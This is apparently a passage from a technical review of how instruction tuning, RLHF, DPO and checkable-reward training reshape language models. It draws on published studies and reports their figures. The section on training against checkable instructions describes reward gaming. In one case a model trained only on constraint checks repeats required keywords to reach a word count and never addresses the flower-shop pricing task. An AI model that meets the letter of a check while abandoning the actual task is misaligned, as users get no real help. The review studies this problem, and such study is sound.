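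Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning mostly suggest that tuning changes how a model uses its existing knowledge rather than adding new knowledge. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used gradients to measure how much each word of the prompt influences each word of the response. After tuning, the words of the instruction influenced the response from beginning to end. The attention layers also captured more word relations involving instruction verbs, and the feedforward layers shifted existing knowledge toward the tasks users ask for. Response tuning trains a model on responses without their instructions, so it cannot directly teach the link between the two, which may be one reason it falls short of full instruction tuning.

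Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for where a model stores facts. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model judged the false statement, they replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the true one. If the model's answer moved toward "true", that position and layer carried relevant knowledge.

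The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after Tülu 3's instruction tuning were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on seven sets of statements, including one from the tuning data. Hidden states from base models almost always worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into tuned models, but those from tuned models often failed in base models. Tuned models evidently can still use the base model's representations of facts, but also develop new ones.

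The models' internal distinction between true and false statements also survived instruction tuning. Du and colleagues averaged the hidden states of true statements and of false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. On statements about cities, a classifier using the base model's direction correctly labeled 85.3% of the instruction-tuned model's states, compared with 84.5% for a classifier using the tuned model's own direction.

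Refusals changed much more. The base model refused 21% of 100 harmful requests, and the instruction-tuned model refused 99%. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction lowered its rate to 79%, while removing the base model's direction had no effect. Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction generally doesn't transfer, but their results are mixed. Adding the base direction made the instruction-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but Meta's fully tuned version refused only 8%.

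None of this explains instruction following itself. Du and colleagues left it to future work because they found it hard to define and hard to test in a base model. A base model can already do their true-or-false task, which includes four worked examples in the prompt. The stable maps therefore show that tuning leaves stored facts in place, which fits the ablations, but they don't show how the tuned model determines what a request calls for.

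### Less variety and weaker adaptation

A tuned model also loses some in-context steerability, which *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to adapt to new information in a prompt when it should override what the model would otherwise predict. For example, a model may have to predict one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. The paper distinguishes this from using examples to elicit a skill the model already has, such as translation.

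One study compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on more than 90 tasks that test how well a model adapts to examples in its prompt, and gave the tuned models whichever of three prompt formats worked best for them. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests that also had examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Tuned models can still learn from examples what task to do, but they adapt less well when the examples contradict what they would otherwise predict.

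Sorensen and colleagues measured variety with 22 tasks, each of which had many valid answers that a program could check. Each model answered every task 100 times. The table shows the average number of distinct valid answers.

| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Without examples in the prompt, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid. More than 70% of the tuned models' answers were valid, but these models repeated themselves so often that Gemma and Qwen averaged only five or six different answers. With three examples, the base models produced more than twice as many different valid answers as the tuned models.

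Tuning can also make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. When Gemma predicted answers to the World Values Survey, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 percentage points before tuning to 22.3 after. Gemma and Qwen got worse on all five tasks of this kind, but Llama improved on four of them, so the effect depends on how a developer tunes the model. Du and colleagues looked for a cause in entropy neurons, which can raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. They found largely the same neurons before and after tuning, so something else must cause the change.

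The tuned models in these comparisons are the developers' final versions, which have usually had further training after instruction tuning, so the losses could come from those later stages. The training objective of instruction tuning does not by itself favor a single answer. If 70% of the training responses to a request open with "Ingredients" and 30% with "Tiramisu", the updates balance out when the model gives the two words those probabilities. But if the data contains only one response to each request and training repeats it many times, the updates keep pushing the model toward that response.

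Spectrum tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' method, uses this property. It trains a base model with the same kind of loss, but each training text contains a task description followed by many different outputs, such as answers from one person or draws from one random process. The method usually matched the base model's steerability. It also restored most of the variety that already-tuned models had lost.

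Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on 3,900 texts in this format whose tasks mainly tested knowledge and ability. On prompts with three examples and no description, this training reduced the number of different valid answers from 37.2 to 21.2. Training on the same number of texts from their own varied tasks reduced it only to 35.5. Supervised training can therefore narrow a model's output even without a preference stage, and the choice of data clearly affects how much.

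Spectrum-tuned models produced more varied output, but on standard tests of ability they scored about the same as the base models and generally below the ordinary tuned versions. They also often ignored requirements such as "In five words".

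## What preference-based training adds

Instruction tuning shows a model good responses, usually written by people or other models, but not what is wrong with the responses it would have written itself. Preference-based training uses judgments about which is better of several responses, which can include the model's own. Such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

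### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They worked in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned from about 13,000 prompts by ordinary instruction tuning.
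2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. A reward model with 6 billion weights learned from the rankings for 33,000 prompts.
3. The instruction-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

The reward model gives each response y to a request x a number r(x, y). For every pair in a ranking, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one, training minimises

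−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The difference between two rewards is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. If one response's reward is 2 points higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

In the third step, training maximises the average, over responses drawn from the model, of

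r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / p(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training and p is a frozen copy of the model it started from. On average, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence of π from p, so the model loses reward for moving away from its starting point.

Training compares each response's reward with the expected reward. It cannot simply follow the reward's gradient back through the sampled words, because the reward is a single number for a whole text and the text consists of discrete tokens. If a tiramisu recipe gets 3 points where the expected reward was 1, the update makes the recipe's tokens more likely. If the model writes another request instead and gets −2, the update makes those tokens less likely. InstructGPT's algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a value function to estimate the expected reward. A later algorithm, GRPO, draws several responses to the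 same request and uses their average reward.

### Why the ideal result is a reweighted distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out what this objective aims at. For a single request, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / p(y) ) ]

Writing r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) puts everything under one logarithm:

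J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The product p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · p*(y), where p* is the reweighted distribution with the reward as its score. This gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p*)

Z doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is p*. Ideal training and ideal decoding-time control therefore have the same target if they start from the same model and use the same score and β.

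Suppose a model gives a good answer to a request 1% of the time, and that we want 90%. The odds have to rise from 1:99 to 9:1, so every good answer needs a weight of 9 × 99 = 891 relative to the others. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If good answers earn 1 point and others 0, a β of 1/ln 891, about 0.147, makes 90% the best compromise:

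| Share of good answers | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.82 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.50 | 0.33 |

Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to always write the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

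In their account, training looks for the weights that bring a network closest to p*, while decoding-time methods leave the weights unchanged and try to sample from p*. Either approach can fail because the reward describes the wrong target or because the method approximates the right target badly.

In practice, p is usually the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. Suppose instruction tuning has already raised the share of good answers from 1% to 30%, which means weighting good answers about 42 times more heavily relative to bad ones. Preference-based training then needs a further factor of only 21 to reach 90%, with a KL divergence of 0.8 nats from the instruction-tuned model. The two factors multiply to the same 891, so the final model is still a reweighting of the base model. Any tuned model can be written this way, so how training finds the weights matters more.

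### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use the same result to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for p* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( p*(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. One can therefore put the log-ratio straight into the reward model's loss and train the language model itself. For each pair, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

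−log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / p(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / p(y_l | x) ) )

DPO training adjusts the log-ratio between the tuned model's and the reference model's probabilities for a response. Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning uses the same log-ratio to compute a reward from a model that has already been tuned.

At the start, π equals p, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and that, after some updates, the preferred response is e² times as likely as before and the rejected one e⁸ times less likely. The log-ratios are then 2 and −8, so the model prefers the right response with probability σ(1), about 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient raises the log probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, weighted by the probability the model assigns to the wrong ranking. That weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs the model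 already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 give the same loss as 2 and −8, but with the first pair the preferred response is less likely than it was before training. DPO can therefore reduce its loss without making the preferred responses in its data more likely.

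DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it needs no sampling during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. But the preference pairs it learns from stay fixed as the model improves.

### Where training has the advantage

Best-of-N and a trained model can share a target but generate very different numbers of tokens per request. If a model writes a good answer 1% of the time, best-of-N with a perfect scorer needs about 230 responses to return a good one 90% of the time. At 100 tokens each, that is 23,000 tokens per request, while a trained model that had reached the target would need 100.

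Tuning takes extra computation, but developers only have to do it once. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to instruction-tune the largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) By the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, the two tuning stages took as much computation as generating about 16 billion tokens with that model. If tuning really replaced best-of-230 sampling on 100-token answers, it would save as much computation as it used after about 700,000 requests, even without counting the computation needed for scoring.

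In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) found that using human feedback during pretraining tended to work better than using it only in later supervised training.

Preference-based training also lets the model learn from bad responses. In instruction tuning, the model sees only contexts that occur in good responses. If it tends to add beaten egg to the last line of an egg-free recipe, or to repeat itself after the fourth paragraph, the training texts may never include the situation where it makes that mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training texts itself, so it encounters these situations, and a low reward makes the mistake less likely.

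*Olmo 3* found that bad examples matter in DPO too. Using stronger models to write the responses in its older preference data barely changed the average score over nine tests, at 55.4 compared with 55.5. The paper suggests that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Adding responses from weak models and always rejecting the worst one raised the average to 57.4. It reached 60.4 with the addition of pairs in which a model with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. These bad responses came from other models, so the contrast helps even when the mistakes are not the trained model's own.

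Training also gets easier as the model improves, whereas best-of-N samples from the same unchanged model for every request. GRPO gets no training signal from a request if all the responses to it earn the same reward, because none is better than average. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success 15% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, that rises to 81%.

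Developers can also repeat the training in rounds. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best model, training a new reward model and then training the language model again, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only had instruction tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that in each of OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning stages, the KL penalty is measured from the model that entered that stage. If the penalty restarts this way, three rounds that each multiply the relative weight of good answers by 10 multiply it by 1,000 in total, but the penalty in each round applies only to that round's factor of 10.

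### Errors that training stores

Preference-based training only approximates p*, and the direction of the divergence affects the kind of error that remains. KL(π ‖ p*) is large when π often writes something that p* makes very unlikely, but omissions add fairly little to it. If p* spreads its probability evenly over ten good recipes and π always writes the same one, the divergence is only ln 10, about 2.3. A network that cannot match the target exactly may therefore lose variety before it loses quality. Supervised training minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the data to the model, which penalises omissions heavily. The direction used in preference-based training may partly explain why fully tuned models gave fewer different answers than base models in Sorensen and colleagues' tests, though supervised training narrowed the output there too.

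Preference-based training also builds the reward model's errors into the weights. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted which response a contractor would prefer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which left little room for a better reward model to score higher on this measure.

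When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this hedging by telling the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. A developer using best-of-N can quickly replace a faulty scorer, but removing a scorer's influence after RLHF takes more training.

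More optimisation can also reduce performance in DPO. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles levelled off or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. The preferred responses also tended to be longer, so models learned to be long-winded. For chat data, the developers kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

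### InstructGPT

InstructGPT's results made RLHF the template for training later assistants. Contractors preferred responses from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

InstructGPT beat the instruction-tuned model of the same size 73.4% of the time, and this is the comparison that isolates the effect of the preference stage. A version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues tuned on FLAN's academic tasks beat the same instruction-tuned model only 29.8% of the time, so in these comparisons the choice of instruction data mattered nearly as much as the preference stage.

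In one example, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, which was also trained on human preferences, wrote the story, although very little of its tuning data was in French.

The test favoured InstructGPT in some respects, because the prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models and the judges came from the same group of contractors that produced the training data. But results were similar for prompts written for GPT-3, and new contractors had much the same preferences. After training, scores on some standard language tests fell below GPT-3's. Mixing in updates on pretraining text reversed most of this drop.

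### Gains at each stage in open models

Recent open recipes publish scores after every stage, which shows what each stage adds. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage includes tasks whose outputs can be checked, such as maths problems and IFEval-style constraints. Lambert and colleagues call learning from such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives the scores after each of these three stages. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

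| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 20.7 → 25.5 → 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | not given |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | not given |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
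| Olmo 3 7B Think | not given | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 19 to 28 points in every case. It had much less effect on IFEval, except in the smallest Tülu model. This fits the preference data, which mostly rewards responses that a judge likes better, and a judge can like a response that breaks a word limit.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, improved scores most on the checkable tests, especially for the Think model, which reasons at length before answering. The larger Think model rose from 34.4% to 47.6% on IFBench in this stage, and its updated version, Olmo 3.1, reached 68.1%. But the same stage lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval score by almost 10 points. "Instruction following" therefore covers at least two skills, and training can improve one while weakening another.

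Safety scores can also fall during later stages of training. Tülu 3 8B's score fell from 93.1 after instruction tuning to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 in the final model.

*STAIF* (2026), a newer training method, starts from Tülu 3's instruction-tuned 8B model. On the strict version of IFBench, that model followed every constraint in 22.1% of prompts. The score was 28.6% with more supervised tuning and 32.9% with DPO. *STAIF* reports that its full method averages 52.7% on IFBench, compared with 46.4% for Gemini 2.5.

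### Training on instructions that a program can check

If a program can check whether a response obeys an instruction, it can supply the reward directly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* does this with IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint and 29 new ones. Each training prompt combines a request with one or more constraints, and the model earns reward for each one it satisfies. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked best, even though the test prompts contain at most three.

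The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they had to collect responses from five other models, which satisfied every constraint only 6% to 26% of the time. Starting from Tülu 3's instruction-tuned model, DPO reached 76.9% on IFEval and GRPO reached 85.8%. The gap was smaller on IFBench, where DPO reached 25.2% and GRPO 28.6%. GRPO could learn from the model's own attempts at every prompt, including hard ones that had no suitable pair of responses for DPO, though the algorithms also differ in other ways.

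However, the results on other tests show what happens when the reward covers only part of an instruction:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, trained on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| The same, trained on constraints and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, trained on constraints | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

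The Qwen model, which had no prior instruction tuning, learned to satisfy most constraints but won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Training for the base models also set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. The objective then rewards a useless response as much as a useful one that passes the same checks.

The paper's example is a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write the recipe but repeat words, while models trained on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. In a more extreme case, a model was asked to work out the best price for a flower shop's plants, include certain keywords and write at least 972 words. It repeated the keywords over and over and never addressed the pricing problem.

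To counter this, the researchers added a bonus when a general reward model also rated the response highly, and a deduction when it didn't. This recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but erased much of the gain on IFBench.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had better results in *VerIF* by checking more of the instruction. A program checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judges softer requirements such as style. The reward is the average of the two verdicts. They trained Tülu 3's instruction-tuned model on 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each. Its score rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2. In their tests, the fully trained Tülu 3 scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 39.9%, but lower on IFEval.

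### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reweighting multiplies the base model's existing probabilities. This rules out little in principle, because softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. The practical question is whether the trained model can do things that the base model would not do in any realistic number of attempts.

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k is meant to show the limit of what a model can do. Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other once in 10,000 attempts. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 51%.

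*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked answers, across several model families and algorithms. It concludes that the base models could already produce every reasoning path found in the trained models, and that the trained models had lost some correct paths. On this view, such training makes existing abilities more reliable and may narrow them.

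This fall in pass@k on some problems must come from the way training approximates the target, because exact reweighting makes a correct answer more likely on every problem if correct answers get higher rewards than wrong ones. For example, an update that helps with one problem can harm another because both depend on the same weights.

The Olmo 3 developers report evidence on the other side. They trained their base model directly on maths problems with checked answers and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition. Pass@1 rose sharply and pass@32 also rose, so they conclude that training pushed the model beyond its initial abilities. They also removed training problems that overlapped with the test and found that random rewards did not improve results, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. But 32 attempts is a small number for testing the limits of the base model, which might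 catch up if given several hundred.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the teacher may have supplied information the base model lacked, so the result is compatible with the claim that rewards alone mostly redistribute probability.

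Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so lucky guesses make a base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

For instruction following, the evidence so far favours redistribution. Peng and colleagues found that Tülu 3's instruction-tuned model scored over 20% higher on IFEval with 64 attempts than with one. Their training raised its single-attempt score by 16 points, so much of the gain could have come from turning responses the model already wrote occasionally into its usual ones.

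The starting model's earlier training also limits which behaviors reinforcement learning can elicit. When the Olmo team applied the same reinforcement learning to two early base models, the one trained on too little reasoning data never started writing longer solutions or checking its own answers.

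## How much of tuning's effect could be had without it

If tuning mostly makes a model more likely to write responses it could already write, most of the model's ability must come from pretraining. *LIMA* (2023), which introduced the set of about 1,000 examples, states a more general version of this idea. Under its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. A fairly small set of examples should then be enough for tuning.

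The hypothesis is hard to test because "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed definitions. Working through a maths problem step by step could count as either. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much tuning changes the model. They have counted the tokens that tuning changes, checked how much of the change fits into the last layer, and counted the bits of information needed to produce it.

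### Most tokens stay the same

Lin and colleagues, who designed the URIAL prompt, had a tuned model answer a request with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and had it rank all possible next tokens. The two models agree if the base model ranks the tuned model's token first. They call a position shifted if the base model ranks that token fourth or lower.

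Across 1,000 requests, the token chosen by Llama-2-7B's chat version was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Tokens outside the top three were similarly rare when Vicuna and a tuned Mistral were compared with their base models. These tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or decline a request, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". In one answer, the base model ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first, and it also matched most details of the dog's weight and length. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

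This kind of count overstates how similar the two models' own responses would be, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text. Once a recipe is under way, the next ingredient is fairly easy to predict. Without the tuned model's text, the base model might write another request instead of answering, and never reach the positions where the two would agree. If agreement at each position were independent, the base model's greedy output would match the tuned model's for ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time.

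### The chess-engine objection

Hewitt and colleagues argue that changes can be hard to find even when few are needed. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. They also note that Llama 2 and its chat version disagree on 22.3% of tokens, which they don't consider negligible.

An experiment with maths problems supports the objection. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Training with SimpleRL left the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged at more than 98% of positions, and training with DAPO left them nearly unchanged at more than 83%. The team then generated solutions with the base model, but took the token from the trained model wherever the two models' probabilities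 differed by more than a set amount. In the reverse experiment, the team generated solutions with the trained model and took those tokens from the base model. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME competition, with token counts per solution.

| Training method | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, trained | Trained model's tokens that close the gap | Base model's tokens that undo the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
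| SimpleRL | 8% | 26% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5%) |
| DAPO | 8% | 45% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |

Most of the base model's tokens that ruined a solution looked reasonable. Two models can therefore agree on almost every token even when one is three times as accurate as the other.

Where the trained and base models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. The corrections for a single solution therefore contain little information. Picking 38 positions in a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 230 bits, and choosing among three tokens takes at most 1.6 more bits per position. But every problem needs its own corrections, and the experiment found them by running the trained model at every step.

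The base model's uncertainty, which nudging relies on, helps to locate the positions that tuning shifts. Fei and colleagues flagged every position where the base model gave its top token a probability below 50%. This caught more than 80% of the shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. A low probability indicates where a change is likely to be needed, but not which token to write. It also misses some changes, because DAPO replaced many tokens to which the base model gave a high probability. Still, Hewitt and colleagues' three rules show that some useful changes are easy to specify without a tuned model.

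How sparse the changes are depends on the training method. In the Qwen team's tests, supervised tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes occurred throughout the response. This fits the results of Venhoff and colleagues, whose steering vectors closed much less of the gap for models trained by imitation.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports another exception to the pattern seen in Llama 2. For a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the rate of disagreement with a base model of 1.5 billion weights fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose again and stayed near 30%. A reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights agreed with the large one throughout, so size alone does not explain the disagreement.

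Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. Yet most of the disagreements were over words such as "wait" and "perhaps", concentrated at the start of sentences. Counting tokens cannot show whether "wait" is a mannerism or the point where the model starts to correct an error.

### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, test how much of tuning's effect a change to the last step of the network can reproduce. They keep the base model fixed and add a trainable matrix ΔW to W, the matrix that turns the final hidden state h into logits:

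z = (W + ΔW)·h

The added term, ΔW·h, is a per-token bias. Unlike a fixed bias it varies with the request, but only through the hidden state that the base model already computes. To find ΔW, Chen and colleagues give the base model and its tuned version the same text and minimise, at every token,

KL(p_tuned ‖ p_adjusted)

The method is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. Under this approach, whatever the new matrix can reproduce counts as superficial, because the layers that combine information from different tokens stay unchanged.

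The table shows results for Llama 2, with Meta's chat versions as the models to imitate. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and its column gives the share of responses that GPT gave the highest harmfulness rating.

| Model | GSM8K, correct | ToxiGen, toxicity | AdvBench, harmful | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 0 | 7% | 41% |
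| 7B tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B with new last layer | 14.0% | 0 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with new last layer | 22.6% | 0 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0 | 0% | 71% |

On toxicity and safety, the new layer closed the whole gap between the base and chat models. Harmful and harmless requests must therefore already differ enough in the base model's final hidden state for a linear map to trigger a refusal. In maths, the layer closed 53% of the gap at 7B and 62% at 13B. It did much better than URIAL or LIMA, but the comparison is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained the layer on questions from the same four sources as the tests.

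The maths result does not carry over fully to other models. The new layer raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 22.4% to 27.7%, about a quarter of the way to the tuned version's 44.0%. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it closed 38% of a much smaller gap between the base and tuned scores.

The results also depend on the position in the response. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that disagreement is most common at the start. The new layer reduced the KL divergence almost to zero there but was less successful later on.

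One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices. With the new last layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and calculated the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. At the first digit of the sum, the base model's most likely token was 8 and the chat model's was 6. In another problem, the model with the new layer did not account for a runner training three times a week.

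Format and capability are hard to separate in these examples. Laying out a solution in steps, which looks like a matter of style, let the model do multiplications it had skipped before. The addition at the end combines several earlier numbers, and a new last layer cannot produce the sum unless the hidden state already contains it.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version that computes the bias as a linear function of the base model's highest logits, without using the hidden state. On the 7B model, this version was as effective against harmful and toxic output, and it raised the GSM8K score to 11.1%. The same matrix, applied to the 13B model without retraining, raised that model's score from 6.6% to 16.8%. Once trained, the matrix can steer the larger model without a tuned model running beside it, which proxy-tuning cannot do.

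### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information it takes to adapt a model, wherever in the network the change occurs. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model's weights θ, as the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the score with access to the model:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program can do many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one. Since "short" has no natural cut-off, Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach against program length.

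Some of their programs put instructions or examples into the prompt, some contain training examples and tune the model on them at run time, and others contain new weights. A program's length includes its Python script and data, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

With a suitable code, storing a passage takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so likelier text takes fewer bits. The tiramisu recipe, with a made-up probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, would take 199 bits, while 100 random tokens from Qwen2's vocabulary would take about 1,700. The measure therefore reflects coverage, because examples of good responses add few bits if the base model already gives them a fair amount of probability.

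The first improvements required only very short programs. Before adaptation, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. If that program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, its script took up 3,704 bits and left about 650 for the examples. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file, and longer programs hardly improved on that.

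Smaller models needed more bits to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes, for its best IFEval score, 68.5%. SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store a new value for every weight, to reach its best GSM8K score.

Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for the tuned versions of these two models. Tuning also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. But tuning had a larger effect on how much information a user has to supply. A base model may need megabytes of examples or new weights to do what a tuned model does with a short prompt.

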